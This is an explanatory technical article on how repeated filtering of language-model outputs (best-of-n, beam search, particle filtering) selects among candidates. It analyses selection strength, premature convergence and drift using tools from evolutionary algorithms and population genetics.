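# Selection strength and premature convergence in the repeated filtering of AI outputs

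## How AI outputs are generated, scored and discarded in rounds

Repeated filtering is a family of methods for getting better outputs from an AI model than its first attempt. A system generates several candidates, scores them, keeps some and continues from those. Such systems solve mathematics problems and write computer programs, and AI developers use much the same procedure to choose texts for training later models. The procedure resembles natural selection and, even more closely, evolutionary algorithms, which computer scientists use to search for good designs by copying and altering the best ones found so far.

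Premature convergence is the loss of variety before a search has found the best outcome it could have reached. It is a long-known problem in evolutionary algorithms, where selecting too strongly can soon leave only near-copies of whatever scored well at the start, and the search stops improving. Filtering AI outputs carries the same risk, because a system may discard a good candidate before its quality shows. A separate risk, easily confused with this one, is that the system may put too much weight on a flawed score. Keeping more candidates for longer can prevent the early discard, but it does not correct a score that ranks the finished answers wrongly.

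### Sampling and scoring

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. For a fixed prompt, a language model is therefore a probability distribution over texts, and *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one. Running the program again draws another text from this distribution.

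Repeated sampling alone can greatly raise the chance of getting a right answer. If one draw is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent draws is right is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, four draws contain a right answer 19% of the time and 64 draws 96% of the time. Long answers are harder because the probabilities multiply. A solution of twenty steps, each right 80% of the time, is entirely right about once in ninety draws. This is the main reason for filtering answers before they are complete.

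The selector then picks among the draws using a proxy score. This score stands in for true quality, which is what the selector wants from an output, whether or not anyone can measure it. For a formal proof the two coincide, since a computer can check the proof. Elsewhere the score usually comes from a reward model, a second trained model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers typically train it on human preferences, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model's error as the average squared difference between proxy score and true quality over the language model's own outputs. This average can be small even when the few highest-scoring outputs are badly overrated, and selection picks those outputs. This is how over-optimisation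 begins, where the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls.

A process reward model scores a partly written output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the score of a step as the probability that the solution so far will end in a correct answer. Golowich and colleagues define it more generally as the expected reward if the same language model continues from that point. Under that definition, a clever first line scores lower if the model is weak and will probably get the second line wrong. Some researchers instead call a step good when every line so far is correct, as Joo and Klabjan (2026) point out in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, but a correct line can still be a poor place to continue from.

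The language model that generates the texts can also score them. In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analyse a search that ranks unfinished texts by the probability the language model assigns them and uses a reward model only at the end.

### One sum, three methods

A model is asked to calculate 17 × 24, which is 408, and works it out line by line. It might produce any of the four opening lines below, shown with made-up scores from a process reward model.

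| Opening line | Answer it leads to | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 + 4 | 344 | 0.7 |
| 10 × 20 + 7 × 4 | 228 | 0.6 |
| 17 × 2 + 17 × 4 | 102 | 0.4 |
| 17 × 25 − 17 | 408 | 0.3 |

The only sound opening has the lowest score, perhaps because it moves away from 24. Real scorers make this kind of error too. In *Particle filtering for better LLM reasoning*, Xu gives an example in which a process reward model scored the first step of a wrong solution at 0.9453 and the first step of the right one at 0.5156. Xu helped develop particle filtering for language models and chose the example to argue for it, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

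Best-of-n draws n complete outputs independently and returns the one with the highest proxy score. When n is four, all four openings run to the end before a reward model scores them. The scored text then includes the working behind 408, so a decent reward model will probably rank that output first. The poor score of its opening line doesn't affect the result, because best-of-n scores only complete outputs.

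Beam search extends several partial outputs step by step and keeps only a fixed number of top scorers at each step. If that number is two, it keeps the openings that lead to 344 and 228 and drops the other two. The model then writes, for example, two continuations of each survivor, the scorer ranks those four, and the search keeps the two with the highest scores. This repeats until the outputs are complete. Unless a later line corrects the mistake, both final answers are wrong, and even a very good reward model can't select 408 because it isn't among them.

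Working systems use somewhat larger numbers. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the search extends each of four partial solutions into 4, 8 or 12 continuations, then keeps the best four of the resulting 16, 32 or 48. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, give each of k partial solutions k continuations and keep k of the k² results. Each continuation adds a whole reasoning step, about a paragraph, whereas older beam search worked word by word. Joo and Klabjan note that beam search becomes best-of-n if every partial output gets a single continuation, since nothing is discarded along the way, and greedy search if only one partial output survives each step.

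Particle filtering, also called sequential Monte Carlo, extends several partial outputs too, but it chooses which to keep at random. At each step it redraws the whole set, with chances proportional to the candidates' weights. This step, called resampling, copies some candidates and deletes others. The four scores in the table add up to 2.0, so if the weights are proportional to the scores, the openings have a 35%, 30%, 20% and 15% chance of being picked on each draw. Four draws with replacement give the sound opening 0.6 copies on average. It disappears with probability 0.85⁴, or 52%, whereas a beam of width two would always drop it. However, the top scorer, which would be the right one in a case scored more accurately, also disappears 18% of the time.

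The rule for turning scores into weights affects each candidate's chance of survival. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) uses the exponentials of the scores as weights. Applied to the table, that rule makes the chances slightly more even, and the sound opening has a 20% chance of being picked on each draw and a 41% chance of disappearing. When weights vary widely, nearly all the copies come from a few candidates, and particle filtering starts to behave like a greedy search. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) tries to correct this tendency.

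After resampling, the model adds a line to each copy, and because it draws at random, identical copies soon differ. For mathematics problems, Golowich and colleagues then choose the finished candidate with the highest score, so their particle filter ends with a best-of-n choice.

All three methods therefore run the same loop of generating, scoring, keeping and continuing. Best-of-n goes round it once.

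### Three ways to miss a good answer

A filter can return 344 instead of the correct answer, 408, for three reasons. The model may never have generated the opening, 17 × 25 − 17, that leads to 408. It may have generated that opening, but the search discarded it at the first step. Or 408 may have survived to the end, but the reward model scored 344 higher.

He et al. reach the same division through a proof, splitting the shortfall of a beam search into the capacity of the language model, the failures of the search, and the accuracy of the reward model that makes the final choice. Their guarantee covers a modified beam search and assumes that the right path is clearly more probable than the alternatives at every step. Under that assumption, the chance of losing the right answer during the search falls exponentially as the number of samples per step grows. More samples or a wider beam do not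 reduce the error in the final choice, so adding computation without knowing which kind of error is responsible may bring no improvement.

When a system returns a wrong answer, checking the final pool for a correct candidate helps identify the cause. If the pool contains one, the system failed to choose it. If not, the model never sampled a correct answer or the system discarded it early. Best-of-n discards nothing before the end, so a pool with no correct answer means the model never sampled one. Beam search and particle filtering drop partial outputs along the way, so the check also requires a log of those outputs. Researchers can have the model finish each one several times and count the correct endings. All of this requires knowing the correct answer, so it works only on benchmark problems and trial runs, and the findings then have to be applied to problems whose answers are still unknown.

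In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the pool check on a large scale. They drew 10,000 solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model of that year, for each of 128 problems from MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems. The pool contained a right answer for 82.9% of the problems after 100 draws and for 98.44%, all but two, after 10,000. They also tried to pick the right answer out of the pool by majority vote and with reward models. Between 100 and 10,000 draws, the success rate of the method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. For more than half of the problems, the pool contained a right answer that the method failed to select. The 98.44% somewhat overstates the model's ability, because solutions were judged only by their final number, and some of the 10,000 attempts will reach it through faulty working. A stronger model or a better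 scorer would also change the size of the gap.

The distinction between solutions that were never sampled and those that were discarded early is less clear-cut. Joo and Klabjan call a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer. If each new continuation is viable with probability p, the probability that all N fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, and any loss beyond that comes from the scoring. But a language model can write a wrong step such as "17 × 20 + 4" and correct it two lines later, so almost every opening is viable under this definition. In practice, it is more useful to consider how often an opening leads to a right answer, and to count a discard as bad if the opening would have done much better than those the search kept.

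### The evolutionary vocabulary

Terms from evolutionary biology fit these methods well. A population is the set of candidates present at one time, and a generation is one round. Fitness is a candidate's expected contribution to the next generation. Variation means the differences among candidates, and inheritance is whatever passes from a candidate to its descendants. A lineage is all current candidates descended from the same starting candidate.

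| | Best-of-n | Beam search | Particle filtering | Retraining on selected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | n complete outputs | partial outputs at one step | partial outputs at one step | outputs of the current model |
| Generations | one | one per step of the answer | one per step of the answer | one per round of training |
| Fitness | returned or not | a fixed number of continuations, or none | expected number of copies | influence on the next model |
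| Source of variation | random draws of whole texts | random draws of the next step | random draws of the next step | random draws from each new model |
| Inheritance | none | the text so far | the text so far | the model's changed parameters |
| Lineage | each output on its own | outputs that share an opening | outputs that share an opening | hard to trace |

Particle filtering and biological selection can be described by some of the same mathematics. *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (2018) describes resampling as giving each candidate a random number of offspring, with the total fixed at N and each candidate's expected number equal to N times its weight, so every candidate has a parent and the run has a family tree. *Genealogical processes of non-neutral population models under rapid mutation* (Koskela, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) proves a result about the shape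 of such trees that covers both biological populations under selection and particle filters. Results from population genetics can therefore apply directly to particle filtering if their assumptions hold. Retraining resembles biological selection less closely, because thousands of selected outputs alter one shared set of parameters and no new output has an identifiable parent.

Filtering AI outputs differs from biological selection in two ways. In nature, whatever leaves more descendants is fitter by definition, whereas a filter measures fitness with a proxy score that can differ from true quality, so the fittest candidate may be a bad one. Inheritance also works differently. Beam search and particle filtering copy the existing text exactly and add variation only at the end, so a wrong first line stays in every descendant, and the model can at most retract it in a later line. Evolutionary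 search with language models gives complete candidates back to the model to rewrite, so a later generation can repair an early mistake, although the repair may have to cross a fitness valley, a series of low-scoring intermediate versions before a better one.

The methods also differ in how long the effects of selection last. Best-of-n selects once per question, and beam search and particle filtering may select dozens of times within a single answer, but none of these selections affects the next question. Retraining carries the effects of selection into all later answers. Huang and colleagues note that best-of-n and similar methods are widely used in post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text.

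In population genetics, selection is "hard" when an individual's fitness does not depend on what the rest of the population is like, and "soft" when it depends on how the individual compares with its competitors (Bell, Kovach and colleagues, 2021, *The ecological causes and consequences of hard and soft selection*). "Hard" in this sense does not mean severe. *Competitive interactions affect introgression and population viability amidst maladaptive hybridization* adds that hard selection is also independent of population density, and describes soft selection as competition for a limited number of vacancies. Frozen Evolution's *All types of selection can exist in two basic forms* gives the examples of removing every animal under 30 kg, which is hard selection, and removing the smallest quarter of the herd, which is soft selection.

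By these definitions, a beam search with two places and best-of-n with n at a million are both soft selection, however few candidates they keep. A fixed pass mark would be hard selection. He et al. add one to their beam search by discarding any next token that appears in too small a share of the samples. The whole population can then fail, a danger biologists associate with hard selection. If that happens, the beam is empty and the algorithm returns a fixed fallback response. Here, "strong selection" means selection in which small differences in score decide which candidates continue, whether the cut-off is absolute or relative.

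## How to measure the strength of selection

Selection intensity is how far one round of selection raises the mean score, measured in standard deviations of the score. The four opening lines for 17 × 24 in the earlier example scored 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.16. A beam search that keeps the top two raises the mean to 0.65, or by 0.95 standard deviations. Redrawing the lines in proportion to their scores raises it on average to 0.55, or by 0.32 standard deviations. Redrawing them with exponentials of the scores as weights raises it on average to about 0.525, or by 0.16 standard deviations. By this measure, the beam search selects six times as strongly as the exponential rule.

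Dividing by the standard deviation makes scorers with different scales comparable. Some researchers leave out the division. *On the Impact of Mutation-Selection Balance on the Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2010), for example, defines selection intensity as the difference between the mean before and after selection, which breeders call the selection differential. According to *Let's Get Ready to Rumble*, a 1993 paper by Mühlenbein and Schlierkamp-Voosen used selection intensity, a concept from population genetics, to predict how fast an evolutionary algorithm converges.

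*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) shows that the selection differential can also be written as the covariance between a trait and fitness. For a filter, the trait is the score and fitness is the number of copies a candidate leaves, relative to the average. Deletions therefore contribute to the differential only if they correlate with the score, so a filter that discards half its candidates at random has an average intensity of zero.

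### Three rules under normally distributed scores

When there are many candidates and their scores follow a normal distribution, truncation selection that keeps the top fraction p has an intensity of φ(x)/p. Here x is the cut-off in standard deviations above the mean, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. In standardised units, the survivors' mean is the integral of zφ(z) from x upwards, divided by p, and that integral equals φ(x). Keeping the top half gives an intensity of 0.80, the top quarter 1.27, the top tenth 1.75 and the top hundredth 2.67.

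In best-of-n, an output that scores higher than a fraction u of everything the model might write outscores n − 1 other independent samples with probability uⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies its chance of being returned by nuⁿ⁻¹. When n is 4, the median output is returned half as often as it would be without selection, and the best output four times as often. When n is 16, the median output is returned about 1/2,000 as often. Averaging the scores with these weights gives the intensity, which is exactly 1/√π, or about 0.56, for n = 2 and mostly needs numerical integration for larger n.

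Tournament selection, a standard rule in evolutionary algorithms, picks n members of the population at random, copies the one with the highest score, and repeats this until the next generation is full. Each winner is the best of n, so the intensity is the same as for best-of-n. Both methods select a little less strongly than keeping the top 1/n of the candidates (1.03 against 1.27 for n = 4), because four random picks sometimes include none from the top quarter.

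Exponential selection gives a candidate with score s a weight of exp(βs), where a larger β makes selection harsher. If the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the weighted scores are also normal, with the same standard deviation and a mean of μ + βσ². The mean rises by βσ standard deviations, so the intensity is βσ. With β = 1, this formula predicts an intensity of 0.16 for the four openings, which matches the direct calculation even though four scores are too few to form a normal distribution. β alone is a poor measure of strength, because the same β = 1 gives an intensity of 3 if the reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 3.

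| Best of n | Selection intensity | Divergence from the unselected model, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 |

Going from 4 draws to 16 adds 0.74 to the intensity, and going from 16 to 64 adds 0.58, at four times the cost.

### Divergence from the unselected model

Language model researchers more often measure strength by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, shown in the last column of the table. It is the average, over the outputs that selection returns, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability after selection to its probability before. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the divergence is of interest because a small value implies that the model largely keeps its existing capabilities.

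For best-of-n, the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n. It comes from weighting each output by nuⁿ⁻¹, where u is the output's rank scaled to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The logarithm of this weight is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n for the winner, which gives the formula. The formula uses only ranks, so the scores don't need to be normally distributed.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had quoted as exact, is only an upper bound. It is exact for continuous scores without ties, where the same output never comes up twice. A language model has a finite set of outputs, but long texts come very close to this case because each one is so improbable. If no output has a probability above δ and no two share a score, the formula overestimates by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With 16 draws and a δ of one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats.

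The formula can overstate the divergence for short answers. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better output almost every time, but this at most doubles its probability, so the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64. A pass/fail score also limits the divergence, for outputs of any length, if the system breaks ties at random. When 5% of outputs pass, the divergence stays below log 20, about 3 nats, however many outputs the system draws.

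### How much of the population still counts

Effective sample size is one divided by the sum of the squared normalised weights. It ranges from 1, when one candidate has all the weight, to N, when all N candidates have equal weights. For the four openings it is 3.9 under exponential weights, 3.6 under proportional weights and 2 for the beam search. It doesn't measure the chance of losing a candidate in the random redraw, and the sound opening still disappears 41% of the time under the exponential rule.

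For a large number N of normally distributed scores, exponential weighting leaves an effective sample size of about N × exp(−(βσ)²). The effective share of the population is the square of the mean weight divided by the mean squared weight. The mean of exp(βs) is exp(βμ + β²σ²/2), so its square is exp(2βμ + β²σ²). The mean of exp(2βs) is exp(2βμ + 2β²σ²), so the ratio is exp(−β²σ²). A single exponential step that matches best-of-4 in intensity reduces the effective sample size to about 35% of N, and one that matches best-of-16 reduces it to about 4%.

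The approximation needs a large population. With 16 candidates, 4% would be less than one candidate, which is impossible. At that strength, the rise in the mean depends on rare, very high scorers with very large weights, and a sample of 16 usually contains none. However the candidates are weighted, their mean score can't exceed the best score in the sample.

The effective share for a tournament of size n is (2n − 1)/n², which follows from a bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). For truncation, it is the fraction kept. The three rules can then be compared at equal intensity.

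| Rule | Effective share at intensity 1.03 | Divergence at 1.03 | Effective share at intensity 1.77 | Divergence at 1.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 37% | 1.01 | 10% | 2.33 |
| Tournament or best-of-n | 44% | 0.64 | 12% | 1.84 |
| Exponential weights | 35% | 0.53 | 4% | 1.56 |

Exponential weighting has the lowest divergence and also the lowest effective share. Its divergence is low because, as Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, it is the exact solution when the aim is a high average score with a penalty on divergence. (Their paper also studies soft best-of-n, which applies exponential weights to a pool of n draws.) But divergence depends on the logarithms of the weights and effective sample size on their squares, so a few very large weights barely affect divergence but sharply reduce effective sample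 size. Divergence suits a system that returns one answer and should stay close to the original model, whereas a search that has to continue from many candidates needs the effective sample size.

*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* modifies a particle filter to flatten the weights when the effective sample size falls to half the number of candidates or below. With normal scores and exponential weights, the effective sample size reaches that threshold at an intensity of 0.83, between the intensities of best-of-2 and best-of-4.

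### From higher scores to better outputs

All of these quantities measure how strongly selection acts on the proxy score. Suppose a scorer assigned every possible output a fixed score at random. Best-of-4 would still have an intensity of 1.03 and a divergence of 0.64 nats, the same as with a perfect reward model, but the selected outputs would be no better on average than unselected ones.

Breeders face the same problem, since they select animals on what they can measure and want improvement in what the offspring inherit. Their standard tool is the breeder's equation. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, gives it as response = h² × selection differential, where h², the heritability, is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from additive genetic effects. *The value of early root development traits in breeding programs*, a study of ryegrass, uses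 another form, in which the response is intensity × accuracy × genetic standard deviation. Applied to AI outputs, this becomes:

rise in true quality = selection intensity × correlation between proxy score and true quality × standard deviation of true quality

The equation describes a regression line. If true quality rises in a straight line with the score, outputs that score i standard deviations above the mean have an expected quality i × ρ standard deviations above the mean, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality.

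Lewis, Blott and Woolliams (2010), in *Genetic Evaluation of Hip Score in UK Labrador Retrievers*, used the equation to work backwards from the slow genetic improvement in the dogs' hips to the intensity of selection breeders must have applied. It was 0.27, the same as breeding from all but the worst 15% of dogs. They also used the equation to predict the effect of a more accurate score. A dog's own X-ray score has an accuracy of 0.59 as a guide to its genes, and an estimate that adds its relatives' records has an accuracy of 0.70. Switching to the better estimate would make progress 1.19 times as fast without excluding any more dogs from breeding.

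Noise in the score lowers its correlation with true quality. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent random error. If the error has the same standard deviation as quality, the correlation is 0.71, and best-of-16 improves quality by 1.25 standard deviations instead of 1.77. If the error's standard deviation is twice that of quality, the gain is 0.79. At a correlation of 0.71, a system needs close to 100 draws to gain as much as it would from 16 draws with a perfect score. Miller and Goldberg's *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* models tournament selection with noisy scores and tests the model on a simple problem, counting the ones in a string. The model accurately predicted how fast the population converged over a wide range of tournament sizes and noise levels.

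With exponential weights and a fixed β, noise in the scores reduces the effective sample size but, in a very large population, doesn't change the expected gain in quality. Noise spreads the scores out, which raises the intensity βσ by the same factor as it lowers the correlation between score and quality. If a noiseless score gives an intensity of 1, the effective sample size is 37% of the population. Adding an error with the same variance as quality cuts this to 14% for the same gain. A mild-looking β with a noisy process reward model may therefore discard most of a population and gain no more than a cleaner score would have gained while keeping much more of it.

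The breeder's equation assumes that score and true quality are jointly normal, which makes the regression line straight. In *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, Houchmandzadeh (2013) objects that the equation's validity relies strongly on the distribution of parental genotypes, which nobody can observe. Hill argues that methods built on such assumptions have worked, citing mainly the large gains in milk yield, though he acknowledges that detailed studies sometimes find curved regressions. The assumption matters more for AI outputs, because selection is often far stronger than in dog breeding and favors scores in the extreme tail. If one output in a thousand exploited a flaw in the reward model and got the top score despite being worthless, such outputs would hardly affect the correlation measured over ordinary samples. Best-of-4 would draw at least one of them 0.4% of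 the time, while best-of-1,000 would do so 63% of the time.

If the correlation is positive, the equation predicts that stronger selection always improves true quality, so over-optimisation can't happen under joint normality. When it does happen, the relation between score and quality must bend somewhere among the high scores, and a correlation measured on typical outputs can't show where.

### Mild selection, many times over

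Hill also notes that the breeder's equation predicts the response only to the first generation of selection, because selection changes the variation that later rounds depend on. Keeping the top half of a normal population leaves survivors whose scores have only 60% of the original standard deviation, so the second round has less variation to select from.

Designers of evolutionary algorithms, which select for many rounds, use a measure called takeover time. Motoki's *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes* defines it as the number of generations the single best individual needs to fill the whole population when only selection operates. Goldberg and Deb introduced the measure in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* and derived it for several selection rules. To derive it for tournaments, let Q be the initial share of the population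 that is not a copy of the best candidate. A tournament of size s selects a candidate from that share only if all s entrants come from it, which has probability Qˢ. After t rounds, the share is Q raised to the power sᵗ.

Running k rounds of tournaments of size s has the same expected effect as running one round of size sᵏ. Four rounds of the mildest tournament, with two entrants, are equivalent to one round with 16 entrants, and ten rounds are equivalent to one with 1,024. Copies of the best candidate fill a population of N after about (ln N + ln ln N)/ln s rounds. For N = 256 and s = 2, that is between ten and eleven rounds.

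This is how a mild rule can remove more variety than a strong one. By Motoki's figures, a single round of tournaments of 16 wipes out about 80% of the candidates, which leaves some 50 of the 256. Eleven rounds of tournaments of two leave copies of one. (Motoki also found that a round of "tournaments" with a single entrant, which ignore the score altogether, wipes out about 37%. That is chance at work, not selection.)

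The same thing happens to the four openings. One exponential redraw gives the sound opening an expected share of 20%. If the scores stay the same, ten such rounds multiply the weights together and have the same effect as one round with β = 10. The expected shares become 70%, 26%, 3% and 1%, and the effective number of openings is 1.8, less than the 2 that beam search leaves after one much stronger round. If later lines instead expose the mistake in 17 × 20 + 4, that opening's descendants begin to score badly, and further rounds help the sound opening if it has survived. If later scores are unrelated to the opening, repeated selection favours none of the four on average.

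Takeover time also has a weakness, because it depends on the last stage of selection. Goldberg and Deb calculate that, for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, selection in proportion to score takes about N ln N rounds. For N = 256 that is around 1,400 rounds, against fewer than eleven for tournaments of two. Most of the 1,400 rounds are spent replacing candidates that are almost as good as the best one, long after the poor ones have disappeared. Tournaments use ranks, so they select just as strongly when scores are nearly equal. This is an advantage only if such small differences in score reflect real differences in quality.

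Takeover time also leaves out new variation. In beam search and particle filtering, every later line is new but no new openings appear, so the calculation fits the openings fairly well. Evolutionary search keeps producing altered candidates, so variety settles at a level that depends on both selection and new variation. *Selection Policies for Equal-Byte Mixed-Precision Quantization of Small Language Models*, a 2026 paper, tracked this in a search for the best way to compress a language model by storing its parts at different precisions. At the start, two candidates differed in 70.8 places on average. After 30 generations of tournament selection, they differed in 14.8. Under random sampling the figure stayed at 69.9, but the best score didn't improve, while the tournament improved it steadily. In this case, improving the score meant losing variety, so a low diversity figure does not by itself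 mean that a search has converged too soon.

### Strength and population size

Population size and selection strength are easily confused because in best-of-n they are the same number. In other methods they can vary independently. For example, a tournament of four has an intensity of 1.03 whether the population is 100 or 10,000. The larger population delays takeover only from about four and a half rounds to about eight, because takeover time grows with the logarithm of population size.

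In beam search, the strength of selection depends on the ratio of candidate continuations to the number kept. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, keeping the best four of 16, 32 or 48 continuations gives a selection intensity of about 1.2, 1.6 or 1.8 at each step. An engineer who increases the number of continuations to explore more widely also selects more strongly, unless they widen the beam in proportion.

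The rule for deleting candidates can also make selection strong. Genitor, an evolutionary algorithm from the late 1980s, replaces one candidate at a time and always deletes the worst. Goldberg and Deb found that even if Genitor picks parents at random, copies of the best candidate initially multiply by a factor of e, about 2.7, in the time it takes to replace a whole population, compared with a factor of 2 for tournaments of two. They attributed Genitor's need for large or multiple populations to the premature convergence caused by this growth.

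Larger populations do not always help. Corus, Lissovoi and colleagues (2021), in *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure*, studied an algorithm that picks parents at random and deletes the worst candidate each time. Their test problem had two equally high peaks at opposite ends of the search space. They proved that, for every population size that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, one side takes over the population soon after the start, and the algorithm then almost certainly needs exponential time to find both peaks. With weaker selection, where the worst candidate was always the parent, the algorithm found both peaks efficiently with a population of reasonable size.

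## Losing candidates by chance

A particle filter can lose a good candidate even when the scorer rates it correctly, because the filter picks survivors at random. In the 17 × 24 example, the opening with the highest score disappeared 18% of the time. Population geneticists call this drift, a change in a population's make-up caused by random sampling rather than differences in fitness. Best-of-n and beam search don't have this drift, because once the model has written the candidates, selection depends only on their scores.

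### Drift among equal candidates

The Wright–Fisher model is the simplest model of drift. In a population of N, each member of the next generation copies a parent picked uniformly at random from the current one. By chance, some parents leave two or three copies and others leave none.

Particle filtering does the same thing when all weights are equal. Multinomial resampling, the simplest form of resampling, makes N independent draws with probabilities proportional to the weights. With equal weights, each draw picks each candidate with probability 1/N, as in the Wright–Fisher model. Weights can be equal when a process reward model has only one line of each solution to score and can't distinguish between them.

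A candidate misses a single draw with probability 1 − 1/N and all N draws with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ. For N = 16 that is 36%, so one round leaves about 10.3 of the 16 lineages on average. As N grows, the share lost approaches 1/e, or about 37%, the figure Motoki found for tournaments with a single entrant.

Lost lineages never return, so repeated rounds eventually leave only one. Tracing candidates back through their parents gives the average time this takes. Two candidates have the same parent with probability 1/N, so their lines of descent take N rounds on average to meet. With k lines there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the next meeting takes about 2N/(k(k − 1)) rounds on average. Adding these times from k = N down to k = 2 gives 2(N − 1), or 30 rounds for 16 candidates. It takes about six rounds to go from 16 lineages to four, eight more to reach two, and another 16 to reach one. The total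 varies a lot from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 17 rounds.

If a filter with 16 candidates resamples after every line of a thirty-line solution, all 16 finished solutions will, more often than not, share the same first line, even if the scorer never rated that line higher than the others.

### When selection overrules chance

Weights usually differ, and then selection and drift act together. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, give the standard formula for the probability that the descendants of a single variant eventually fill a population of constant size N, which geneticists call fixation:

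(1 − exp(−2s)) / (1 − exp(−2Ns))

Here s is the variant's fitness advantage. A variant with an s of 0.1 leaves about 10% more copies per round than the others, and one with an s of −0.1 leaves about 10% fewer. As s approaches zero, the probability approaches 1/N. With exponential weights and β = 1, a candidate whose score is always 0.1 below the rest has an s of −0.1.

| Candidates | 10% handicap | No difference | 10% advantage |
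|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.009 | 0.063 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 0.0000006 | 0.016 | 0.18 |

With four candidates, the handicap has little effect. With 16, it cuts a candidate's chance of taking over to about a seventh of its neutral chance, the chance it would have by luck alone, and with 64 it leaves practically none. The outcome depends on the number of candidates, N, times the handicap, s, because drift takes a number of rounds proportional to N to settle which lineage wins, and selection has a small effect in each round. If N times s is 0.1, a candidate keeps 90% of its neutral chance. At 1 it keeps 31%, and at 5 about 0.05%. In a filter with 16 candidates, drift therefore outweighs any fitness difference much below 6%.

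In the last column, a candidate with a 10% advantage still disappears 81% of the time when N is 16. A larger population doesn't improve that candidate's chances, because it is most at risk in the first few rounds, when it has only one or two copies. But a larger population starts with more good candidates. If one opening in 16 is good, a population of 64 contains four on average, and 55% of the time their copies take over the population.

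The formula assumes that all descendants inherit the same advantage or handicap. This fits text poorly, because a process reward model gives each new line its own score. An opening that looked weak can therefore produce descendants that score well, if any survive. In a small population, drift can also carry a truly inferior variant to fixation, which is one way to cross a fitness valley.

### The family tree of a particle filter

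When all candidates have equal weights, their family tree follows from the Wright–Fisher model. *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems*, by Koskela, Jenkins, Johansen and Spanò, extends the result to unequal weights. It proves that as the number of candidates in a filter grows, the family tree of a fixed number of the final ones approaches Kingman's coalescent. In this standard model of ancestry from population genetics, lines of descent merge two at a time, and every pair is equally likely to merge next.

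Unequal weights make lineages merge faster. Under multinomial resampling, the probability that two candidates have the same parent is the sum of the squared normalised weights, which is one divided by the effective sample size. A round with an effective sample size of 4 therefore merges lineages four times as fast as a round with 16. If 16 candidates had an effective sample size of 4 before every redraw, they would all share an ancestor after seven or eight rounds instead of 30. These figures are rough because the theorem describes large populations.

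The theorem also needs strong conditions. The weights, before normalisation, must stay within fixed limits, and the chance of moving to any given state must be similar from every starting state. The expected time to a common ancestor for n out of N candidates then lies between two multiples of 2N(1 − 1/n). Even if weights can vary by only a factor of two in either direction, the upper limit is more than 250 times the lower one.

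Text generation violates the second condition because a longer text can only come from its own beginning. For example, "17 × 20 + 4" can never become a continuation of "17 × 25 − 17". The paper's simulations suggest that the time scale holds in more cases than the proof covers. In a case that violated both conditions, with up to 8,192 candidates tracking a randomly drifting quantity, the time to a common ancestor still grew in proportion to N. That is encouraging for language models, but the influence of the simulated quantity's past values tended to fade, whereas a text retains everything written so far.

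Jacob, Murray and Rubenthaler (2013), in *Path storage in the particle filter*, had already put a limit proportional to N log N on the time it takes all N candidates to share an ancestor. The limit requires bounded weights, but not similar chances of moving between states. They also suspect, but do not prove, that unequal weights would only shorten this time. Their drawings show the typical result as a tree with a long bare trunk and a small crown, where the trunk is the history that all surviving candidates share.

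*Weak Convergence of Non-neutral Genealogies to Kingman's Coalescent* (2021) extends the theorem to the tree's development as a whole, where the original covered only its state at any finite set of times. Koskela and colleagues also simplify the proof, correct an error common to several earlier results and use a slightly different time scale, but the limit is still Kingman's coalescent.

### Drawing more evenly

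Systematic resampling avoids much of this drift. It lays the candidates end to end along a line, each with a length equal to its weight, and places N evenly spaced pointers on the line from one random starting point. Each candidate gets one copy for each pointer that lands on it, so a candidate that should get 1.4 copies on average always gets one or two.

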